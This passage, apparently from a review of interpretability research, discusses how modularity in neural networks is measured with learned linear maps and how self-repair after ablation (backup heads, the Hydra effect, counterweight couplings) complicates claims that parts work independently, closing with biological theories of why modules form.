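Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three levels. Let $h$ be the list of activations in one layer. They look for a matrix $Q$ that sorts the activity into three blocks:

$$z=Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

Two blocks belong to the two functions under study, and the residual holds everything else. A layer always carries information about more than two functions, so without a residual the method would have to force all of it into one block or the other. The levels differ in what $Q$ may do:

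- For unit-level modularity, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so the two functions must use disjoint sets of them.
- For orthogonal modularity, $Q$ may rotate the space ($Q^\top Q=I$).
- For linear modularity, $Q$ may be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a set limit.

Each level includes the one before it, so the strictest level at which two functions separate describes how the network has arranged them.

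To remove function A's block, the researchers transform the activity, set the block to zero and transform back:

$$h'=Q^{-1}P_A\,Q\,h,$$

where $P_A$ zeroes A's coordinates and leaves the rest alone. In networks with known tasks, they find $Q$ by training it together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, to reduce

$$L=L_{\text{task}}\big(f_A(z_A),y_A\big)+L_{\text{task}}\big(f_B(z_B),y_B\big)+\lambda L_{\text{reg}} .$$

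Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the correct outputs, and the last term keeps $Q$ within its level. This loss rewards each block for containing enough information to perform its own task. It doesn't reward the damage caused by removing a block, or penalise a block for also holding information about the other task. Training therefore doesn't directly optimise for a double dissociation, though the team saves the version of $Q$ that scores best on a rough measure of selective damage.

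### Removals in recurrent networks

The causal evidence comes from recurrent networks with 256 neurons. One set learned eleven tasks, and Saha and colleagues tried to separate two that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh neurons, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

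Earlier researchers had judged the tanh networks non-modular by comparing how much each neuron's activity $h_i$ varies across trials of the two tasks:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)-\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)+\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)} .$$

Fractional task variance is 1 for a neuron that varies only during task A and −1 for one that varies only during task B. Its absolute value was above 0.5 for 74% of the softplus neurons but only 30% of the tanh neurons. A softplus neuron can stay near zero throughout a task, which may make it easier for neurons to specialize in particular tasks.

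The next table gives the double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two side effects. The last row comes from a different task, described below.

| Network | Disjoint neurons | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unlike tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unlike tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

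In the softplus network, the tasks separate at every level. In the tanh network, removing neurons shows no separation, and searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. But rotating the axes reveals a clear double dissociation in the same network.

The index can't reach 1 here because a response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, and a random direction would do so a fifth of the time. The intact networks score above 95%, so a task reduced to guessing would lose about 75 to 80 percentage points. By that standard, the softplus network comes close to perfect separation, while the tanh network gets about three-fifths of the way. The figures for invertible maps in the first two rows are the best the researchers found over all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried.

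The motion and colour networks receive noisy evidence about both properties at once, and a context signal indicates which one to report. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten networks; guessing would give 50%.

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

With these averages, the smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6 points, which gives an index of 0.278. This is stronger separation than it may seem, because accuracy can't fall far below 50%, which limits the index to about 0.37. The separation appears only with an invertible map. No choice of neurons or rotation came close, which suggests that the motion and colour directions are not perpendicular, as in the second two-neuron example.

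These functions are only partly independent. Removing the residual (last row of the table) lowers performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so each task also needs activity that belongs to neither block. Changing the unit from neurons to directions revealed two specialised parts, but both tasks still rely on shared activity outside them.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

In vision and language models, Saha and colleagues tested whether one block of the activity captures an image's content and another its style, and whether one block captures a sentence's meaning and another its grammar. They did this without removing anything.

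To train the blocks for images, they redrew each of 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. The content block has to give similar activity for two versions of the same scene in different styles, and the style block for two scenes in the same style. For the content block, the loss is

$$L_A=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_A(x_i),z_A(x_i^+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_A(x_i),z_A(x_j^-))/\tau\big)},$$

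where $x_i^+$ is the same scene in another style, the $x_j^-$ are other images, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity. The loss for style has the same form. For language, the pairs were paraphrases of a sentence and sentences with the same grammar but different words.

The test showed each of 100 new scenes in each of 100 new styles, so every image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. The researchers looked up each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In the next table, the style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by that share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content block, divided by that share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The language scores run from 0 to 1, where 0 means that searching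 the wrong block finds the matching sentence as often as searching the right one, and 1 means that searching the wrong block never finds it.

| Measure | Disjoint coordinates | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style ratio, Swin-Base | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Content ratio, Swin-Base | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Grammar score, GPT-2 XL | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Meaning score, GPT-2 XL | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

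Most of the other vision models showed a similar pattern, but in the ResNet family, an older convolutional design, no map separated style well.

These results show where information is, but not whether the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction in the activity predicted the strength of the motion evidence well ($R^2=0.77$), yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing a style block that finds matching styles might have just as little effect. The researchers propose removing the content block to see whether a vision model loses its ability to recognise objects but can still judge texture.

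The zeros in the first column are also weak evidence about the neurons in other studies of language models. The layer representation in GPT-2 XL is the residual stream, and no activation function acts on its coordinates one at a time, so there is little reason to expect the model's functions to line up with those coordinates. Neurons inside an MLP block each pass through an activation function, so they are more plausibly natural units. Li and Subramani found that replacing such neurons with learned features, which are directions in the residual stream, hardly changed how specific the circuits were in Gemma 2 2B. The large gain from rotation in the tanh networks may therefore not carry over to MLP blocks.

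### Whether a flexible map could separate anything

An invertible map can turn any two different directions into separate coordinates, however close together they are. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, two kinds of information that a linear readout can tell apart will often end up in separate blocks. Separation under such a map would therefore be very weak evidence that the blocks work independently, unless they also passed a test that the map wasn't trained to pass.

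The removals in recurrent networks are such a test. Saha and colleagues ran each network on 500 new trials per task with a block removed at every time step, so the altered activity fed back into the network's later computation. If the map had only relabelled the activity, removing a block probably wouldn't damage one task and spare the other.

They also ran several controls on the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps that stretch the space by the same factors but in random directions. These scored 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.261 for the learned maps in this experiment. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Stretching alone evidently doesn't create a double dissociation, and neither does the training procedure when there is nothing to learn. But a learned map can easily outscore both controls, because a random direction rarely matters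 to any task and shuffled answers contain no information to put in a block. Neither control tests what happens when two real functions share their machinery.

Tests on pairs of overlapping tasks come closer to answering that. The researchers tried to separate the task of reporting the stronger stimulus from a version with a delay between the stimuli, and from a version in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never rose above 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. In a vision model, they tried to separate the exact content of an image from the digit it showed. This failed, as it should have, because the content determines the digit.

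These are the most convincing controls, because the method had real information to work with and still found no separation. They are also extreme cases, since a network that uses one comparison mechanism for both versions of a task can't lose the ability to do one and keep the other, whichever map is used. The experiments don't test intermediate cases, where two functions share perhaps half of their machinery and a flexible map might exaggerate how separate they are.

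A map with a high condition number can turn small errors in the activity into large ones. Some of the maps for vision models had condition numbers of about 10,000, fifty times the value in the two-neuron example where an error of 0.01 became an error of 1. The team reports that separation also occurred with much lower condition numbers, so the main finding doesn't depend on extreme stretching. Where a rotation works, it is still the better choice for removing a function in practice, because it doesn't amplify errors.

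### Two studies of language models

Han and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for different kinds of thinking, while Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as that task. Much of this apparent conflict also comes from the choice of unit. Li and Subramani's result is for attention heads and whole MLP blocks. When the two teams tested MLP neurons, both found them fairly specific. The table shows how the studies differ.

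| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | MLP neurons | Heads and MLP blocks, or MLP neurons |
| Selection | Top 0.1% by total score on a task | Top 10% on each example, kept if they recur in half the examples |
| Neurons removed | 1,311 to 2,523 | 2,242 on average in Gemma 2 2B |
| Tasks | 46 in four domains | 6 |
| Comparison | Tasks in the same domain or in others | The task's own circuit or those of other tasks |
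| Main replacement value | Value on an alternative prompt | Zero |
| Correct answer | Beats one alternative, on both prompts of a pair | Beats every other token |
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 2 to 4 billion parameters |

Li and Subramani provide the best evidence that the unit matters, because they changed the unit while keeping the models, tasks and type of removal the same. With both attribution methods, the specificity gap was far larger for neurons.

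This comparison changes the amount removed as well as the unit. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, and a typical component circuit found with EAP-IG contains about 22 of the 26 blocks, or about 200,000 neurons. The neuron circuits contain about one-ninetieth as many. Even a component circuit with three blocks would contain over 27,000 neurons. Whole blocks might therefore look unspecific because they are the wrong unit, or because each one contains so many neurons. Removing equally large sets of neurons scattered across all the blocks would help distinguish these explanations.

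The 0.1% and 10% selection rules produce sets closer in size than those percentages imply. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits in Gemma contain only about 0.9% of the neurons, because few neurons rank in the top 10% on half of a task's examples. That is still nine times the share in the main experiment by Han and colleagues, and both teams found that separation weakens as the sets grow. But the share of neurons removed can't fully explain the difference in results. When Han's team removed 1% of the neurons from one model, tasks in other domains lost about 6 points, whereas four of the six tasks in Gemma lost more than a quarter of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was removed.

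The rules also favour different neurons. A neuron with a very large effect on a few examples can enter a set chosen by total score, but not a set limited to neurons that recur across examples. Requiring recurrence may favour neurons that respond to a task's template, as the shared features for the IOI task seem to do.

The range of tasks affects what each study could have found. Han's team can compare tasks within a domain because each domain has at least eight. Li and Subramani's six tasks include no tests of grammar or social reasoning, and three of the six are multiple-choice questions. Their two sets of science questions come closest to forming a domain, and the neuron circuits for these two sets overlap far more (0.35 to 0.56) than those for any other pair of tasks (at most 0.19). The two teams also describe similar numbers in opposite terms. Han and colleagues treat an average overlap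 of 0.13 within a domain as substantial, whereas Li and Subramani say that circuits with overlaps of up to 0.19 barely overlap.

The type of removal seems a less likely explanation for the conflict, because both teams' main findings held when they changed the replacement value. But neither team tested whether its scoring rule affected its results. Suppose a removal makes a model answer a sum with a word instead of a number. Li and Subramani would count this as an error, while Han's team would still count it as correct if, on both prompts, the right number remained more likely than the one alternative. General damage to a model's output would therefore produce larger measured side effects in Li and Subramani's study of smaller models, even if the circuits were equally separate.

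Model size could have the same effect, and the two studies differ in both size and scoring rule. Scoring the same set of removals under both rules would isolate the effect of scoring. Testing the effect of size separately would require running the same six tasks on a model with tens of billions of parameters, and the removals would need to include heads and whole MLP blocks, which Han and colleagues did not test.

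## Whether removing a part shows that the rest does not depend on it

Even when researchers remove the right unit, the result can be hard to interpret. If a model does almost as well after they ablate a sub-network, the sub-network may have been unimportant, or other parts may have made up for the loss. The first explanation suggests that the rest of the model is independent of the sub-network, since it works as it did before, while the second suggests the opposite, since other parts responded to the removal.

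Early studies of self-repair mostly described this compensation as a backup that becomes active when a part is removed. More recent evidence suggests that much of it already happens in the intact model.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The IOI task provided the first well-documented case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the 26 attention heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small lead the model to answer "Mary", the name that the prompt mentions only once. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The three name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. On average, the intact model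 scores the correct name 3.56 logits higher than the other name.

To ablate a head, Wang's team replaced its output with its average over prompts that used the same sentence template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name is repeated. When the team ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although the ablation should have ruined the task. Eight other heads, which the team called backup name movers, now supplied the answer. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name.

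The three name mover heads, which write the answer, would seem almost dispensable if judged by ablation alone. Backup heads also complicate tests of whether a circuit is sufficient. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 logits of the whole model's score, while the full 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. However, removing the name movers breaks the smaller circuit but not the whole model.

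Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $C$ the circuit. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, which means that the circuit and the model should respond in the same way to the same damage. The 26-head circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. A deliberate search found sets for which the gap reached 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original score, so even this circuit left out parts that matter once others are gone.

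Wang's team suspected that the backups came from dropout during training, which rewards a network for having spares.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They had Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B complete 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its outputs with those from other prompts.

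One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because ablation also removes input that later layers depend on.

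When McGrath's team ablated an attention layer, two changes in later layers made up for part of the drop in the preferred token's score. A later attention layer often contributed more to the score, as layer 20 did after the removal of layer 18. The late MLP blocks, which lower the score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

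The MLP response became more important with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 it accounted for almost all of the compensation. At that layer, a linear fit between compensation and the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. A backup mechanism that simply switches on would not obviously follow the size of the lost effect so closely.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish erasure from self-repair. An early part contributes $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and a later part contributes $f$, so the output is $y=x+f$. In erasure, $f=-x$, so the later part always cancels the early one. In self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though the later part cancels $x$ only in erasure.

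### Rescaling and anti-erasure

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

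Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation and identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

One of them is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model converts it into logits. Let $S$ be the size of the stream before an ablation and $S'$ its size afterwards. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

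$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that $S/S'=1.02$. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. An expansion of 2% has made up for more than half of the loss, although no later neuron or head has done anything different.

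The residual stream usually shrinks when a head is removed. In a test of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where it contributed most, the stream shrank on 91% of them when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling the stream makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

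The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that depends on the head subtracts $0.7x$. If removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting anything, the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for 10% or more of a head's contribution in this way. However, different neurons compensate on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens, and many other neurons made small changes that partly cancelled out.

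### Measuring an ablation as a dose

An ablation at a single value shows that a later part changes, but not how the change depends on the amount removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore vary the amount in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In their main task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact asserted, and keep the pairs that the model judges correctly.

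They look for a core, one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. Suppose that a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. With midpoint $m=(a+a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta=a'-a$, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta .$$

The dose $\lambda$ is the amount of the original signal that remains. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the neuron at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, its usual value on the false statement.

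Each experiment then nests a second intervention inside the first. With the core at dose $\lambda$, the researchers take some later direction $r$ (usually a single neuron, sometimes a direction in an attention head's output) and replace its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where the core is also at dose $\lambda$. The contribution of $r$ is the margin that this second replacement removes:

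$$E_r(\lambda)=D_\lambda-D_{\lambda,\;r\to r'} .$$

$D$ is the margin by which the model favours the right verdict. $E_r$ is positive when $r$ supports the right verdict and negative when $r$ opposes it. The core is at the same dose in both runs, so its own effect on the margin largely cancels out.

Ahmad's team finds that, over a limited range of doses, the contributions approximately follow a straight line:

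$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both statements and gives $r$ no information about which is true, so $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope $\gamma_r$, the coupling, measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through $r$. A direction is a counterweight if its slope is negative, because it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, because it passes the signal on.

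A hypothetical direction with own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model, where the dose is 1. It contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 1 + 3 = 4 at a dose of −1. Own and $\gamma$ stay the same throughout, and the contribution rises only because $\gamma$ is negative and the dose is lower. A researcher who measured the direction only before and after removing the core's signal would see its contribution change from negative to positive and might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

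### Results in four models

Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions before running the experiments, using the weights to find those that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "fake". The core could affect 81 of them. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights.

| Model | Share of verdict carried by the core | Directions tested | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out $R^2$ | Correlation with weights |
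|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 16 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 23 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The strongest counterweight in Gemma is a neuron that promotes the word "wrong". Between the intact model and a dose of −1, its contribution rose from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements and from −0.72 to +0.61 on false ones. In a sample of 50 pairs, this neuron alone restored 17% of the margin that the core swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. The couplings in Llama were far weaker.

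The 13 other directions may not be independent of the core. Seven had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The ratio of counterweights to relays also can't be generalised, since it depends on how Ahmad's team chose the directions.

The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The table's sixth column gives the share of the variance in these new measurements that the lines explained. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range. The lines had separate values of *own* for true and false statements but a single slope. With only one value of *own*, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

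The last column compares the strength of the coupling with a measure based only on the weights. For each direction, this measure is how closely the vector that the core adds to the residual stream aligns with the weights that $r$ uses to read the stream, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Better-aligned directions generally had stronger couplings, which suggests that the couplings come from the trained network rather than the experimental procedure. But alignment can't predict a coupling's sign or exact size, and it tracks a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as the slope. Versions of the four models without instruction training also had the counterweights.

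### Where the law holds

The law applies only to doses between −1 and 1, which keep the core between its normal values on the two statements. Below −1 the responses usually level off, and only ten of the 68 directions continued to follow their lines.

Even within this range, a curve with a quadratic term fit the held-out doses better than a straight line, reducing the squared error about sixfold. The curvature was small, and allowing for it hardly changed the slopes, so "approximately linear" is a fair description. But the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, where any smooth response would have been fairly easy to predict, so accurate predictions there don't show that the response is linear.

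Comparing partner statements can also make a nonlinear response look linear. In the example with core activations of 6 and 2, suppose that a later neuron stays at 0 while the core is at 4 or above, and rises by 1 for each unit that the core falls below 4. In the intact model, the later neuron is at 0 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, a difference of −2. At a dose of ½, the core is at 5 and 3, and the difference is −1. At doses of 0, −½ and −1, the difference is 0, 1 and 2. These differences lie on a straight line, even though the neuron has a threshold and a slightly weaker core signal would not affect it on the true statement.

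A straight line therefore shows that a direction responds to the core over values that the core takes on ordinary statements, but it doesn't prove that the direction responds continuously on every prompt. In this example the neuron is already active on every false statement, so it isn't a backup that becomes active only after damage.

### Back to the backup heads

The same law partly explains the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ahmad's team treated two of the three name movers, both in layer 9, as the core and used 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Ten heads from earlier research on the task lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

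Most of the coupling came from a negative name mover in layer 10, which other research has shown suppresses whatever token the model is about to copy. Its slope was −0.886, or 71% of the total for the seven heads. Five of the seven heads listed as backups also followed the law, with slopes from −0.018 to −0.127. The slopes of the other two backups were indistinguishable from zero.

The remaining head, a negative name mover in layer 11, had a curved response. It seems to receive the core's signal largely through the negative name mover in layer 10. When the researchers controlled the layer 10 head along with the core, the layer 11 head's response became almost straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. So a part can look weakly coupled to the core because a third part absorbs most of the change.

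The count of seven heads out of ten depends on how the analysis is done. All ten passed with a different reference value, and two of the seven no longer passed when the fit excluded the intact model. The sizes of the slopes are more informative. Much of the apparent compensation by spare heads was a weakening of one head's opposing effect.

### What this means for independence

If another part of the network compensates for a removed part through a coupling that already existed, the two parts depended on each other in the intact model. The compensating part's activity depended on the removed part, and the removed part's net effect on the output depended on the compensating part. A small loss after the removal is then the difference between two sizeable effects. It measures what the model loses overall, but doesn't show that the rest of the model works independently of the removed part.

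The law also has a simple relation to interaction, the harm from removing two parts together minus the sum of the separate harms. If "removing" the core means lowering its dose from 1 to $\lambda$, and removing $r$ means swapping in its partner value, the interaction is

$$E_r(\lambda)-E_r(1)=-\gamma_r(1-\lambda).$$

Counterweights therefore produce positive interactions, and relays produce negative ones. But a true backup would also produce a positive interaction. The table compares three invented directions that all have an interaction of 3 when the dose falls to 0.

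| Direction | Contribution at dose 1 | At dose ½ | At dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight, own = 1, $\gamma$ = −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Counterweight, own = 3, $\gamma$ = −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Reserve that is idle until the core's signal is almost gone | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing each direction from the intact model identifies the counterweight with own = 1, because the model does better without it. This test can't distinguish the other two. The counterweight with own = 3 contributes nothing overall because its own support and its opposition to the core cancel exactly. Its existing coupling to the core is visible only at an intermediate dose. The two effects nearly cancel in some of Llama's weak directions.

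### Which ablations reveal compensation

Compensation is easiest to miss when researchers ablate one part at a time and record only the final output. Choosing a different replacement value for the ablated part doesn't solve this. Han and colleagues found that their main result held under three types of ablation, which is good evidence that the damage was selective, but later components can still compensate under all three.

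The usual replacement values also amount to doses that nobody chose. Setting the core neuron in the earlier example to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, well outside the range of the law, and a dose of 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero or any other fixed value for both statements removes the core's information about which one is true but doesn't reverse it. Removing that information can raise the invented counterweight's contribution from −2 to 1, but raising it to 4 requires a swap.

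Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but pairs with a small contrast get very large doses. The largest in the true-or-false task was 5.1 in either direction. In GPT-2 small, doses fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of pairs for one of the two name movers and 8% for the other. Replacement with values from random true and false statements gives a dose of about 1, which changes almost nothing, or about −1, which reverses the signal, with roughly equal chances. Differences in dose could account for some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad's team didn't test the law on ordinary text.

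Measuring the other parts again after removing the core reveals compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks components by how much more damage removing each one causes once the core is gone, and this recovers the documented backups in the IOI circuit. The paper also proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. But the method compares only the intact core with the removed core, so it can find the parts that compensate without showing whether they were already responding to the core. Turning the core down by intermediate amounts can show this. The adversarial ablation in VPD also uses intermediate settings and can expose two parts that cancel each other out, although it never turns down the parts rated as fully needed.

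The core may need to include several parts. In Mistral, when researchers slightly disrupted both core neurons together, the later directions responded by more than the sum of their responses to each neuron alone. Disrupting only one neuron leaves the other to carry part of the signal, so the test can understate how much the later directions depend on the core.

### What the earlier explanations still cover

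Rescaling is still a source of compensation. Ahmad's team found that it could account for at most 4.5% of the response in the directions they checked, but their method swaps the core's value, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, while deletion usually does. Rushing and Nanda's advice to avoid zero ablation or hold the normalisation factor fixed still applies. Compensation through rescaling is also weak evidence about whether two mechanisms are connected, because rescaling amplifies everything in the stream at once.

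Anti-erasure fits the new account. A neuron that subtracts 70% of whatever a head adds counteracts that head, and the late MLP blocks in Chinchilla that push down the preferred token also counteract a signal. The dose experiments add evidence that this opposition varies smoothly with the signal it opposes.

Some backup heads may not work this way. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, other heads almost stopped suppressing copying, and the backup response grew. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed copying less, but the backup heads hardly responded. Backup heads may therefore respond to a change that reaches them indirectly, through other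 components. That would still be dependence, but not the simple kind in which each later part receives the core's output directly and counteracts it.

Rushing and Nanda offer a broader hypothesis about why later heads can do the same job. Each layer may correct the errors that remain in a draft answer held in the residual stream. An early name mover would move the name and, in doing so, remove the signal that triggers the move. If that head is missing, the signal would remain and trigger a later head instead. As evidence, they found that the backup heads move names on ordinary text even when nothing has been removed, and on the IOI task when they receive the residual stream as it was before the name movers acted.

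Ahmad's team found a pattern in GPT-2 small that fits this hypothesis. The strength of a later head's coupling correlated with how well the name movers' output aligned with the weights that determine where the head attends (0.82), but not with those that determine what it copies. The name movers' output may therefore keep later heads from attending to a name that the model has already found. The hypothesis can't apply to every head, because Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

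Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation goes beyond their evidence. They tested one kind of judgement in four models and one task in GPT-2 small, and they acknowledge that a part with almost no coupling in the intact model could still switch on after an ablation. They also suggest that released counterweights may help a model recover a skill that researchers have tried to delete, but they haven't tested this.

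## How training history forms and rearranges the parts

Most of the experiments so far examine a network whose weights have stopped changing. But developers often keep training a model to adapt it to new tasks. A part that is separate today may have formed early or only recently, and further training may move its function to other weights. Any method that locates a part and later uses that location depends on the function staying there.

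### Goals that change but share sub-goals

Biologists were studying how modules form long before anyone looked for them in large language models. Living things have modules at many levels. *Evolution of Modularity* gives the example of protein subunits, which keep their function when researchers fuse them to other proteins. But when researchers evolve circuits on a computer, by repeatedly mutating them and keeping the best performers, the resulting circuits usually aren't modular.

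In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon attributed the difference in modularity between simulated and biological networks to their goals. Simulations usually keep one goal, whereas an organism's environment changes. Kashtan and Alon therefore evolved networks while repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same sub-goals in different ways. The networks became modular and adapted quickly after each switch.

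A circuit with four inputs shows why this might happen. Under one goal, it must output 1 if the first two inputs differ *and* the last two differ. Under another, it must output 1 if the first two differ *or* the last two differ. Both goals require the same two comparisons. A circuit with a separate part for each comparison can switch goals by changing only its last step, while a circuit that mixes the comparisons together may need changes throughout. When goals keep switching, circuits that need fewer changes have an advantage.

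The usual measure of modularity in this research compares the links inside groups of nodes with the number expected by chance:

$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

$L$ is the total number of links, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of link ends at the group's nodes. If a network has ten links, with four inside each of two groups and two between them, each group contributes 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so $Q$ is 0.3. Like the normalised cut, $Q$ measures only how the network is wired.

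Kashtan and Alon suggest that switching goals moves the population towards a region where the best networks for the different goals lie close together, and that the networks there are modular. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve exactly to explain why modules appear quickly when goals switch and why evolution speeds up.

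In an invented example, a unit multiplies input $x$ by $a$ and input $y$ by $b$, adds the results, and has to output $x$. In one environment $y$ always equals $x$, so any weights with $a+b=1$ work, and training that starts from zero ends at $a=b=0.5$. In a second environment $y$ always equals $-x$, so the unit needs $a-b=1$, and training moves the weights to the nearest solution, $a=1$, $b=0$. The unit no longer depends on $y$, and because these weights work in both environments, later switches don't change them.

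In this example, the variety of the data matters but the order doesn't, because training on both environments at once would give the same weights. A language model also trains on varied text, so it may be under some of the same pressure even though its goal, predicting the next token, never changes. But adapting quickly is an advantage only if the goal changes over time, so that part of the explanation doesn't apply to ordinary training.

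### Other reasons for modules to form

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides biology's explanations of modularity into two classes. In the first, modules give an advantage, such as stability or the ability to evolve quickly. In the second, they are a side effect of how networks change, for example when evolution duplicates a gene or a whole subsystem. Han and colleagues' argument from interference in language models belongs to the first class.

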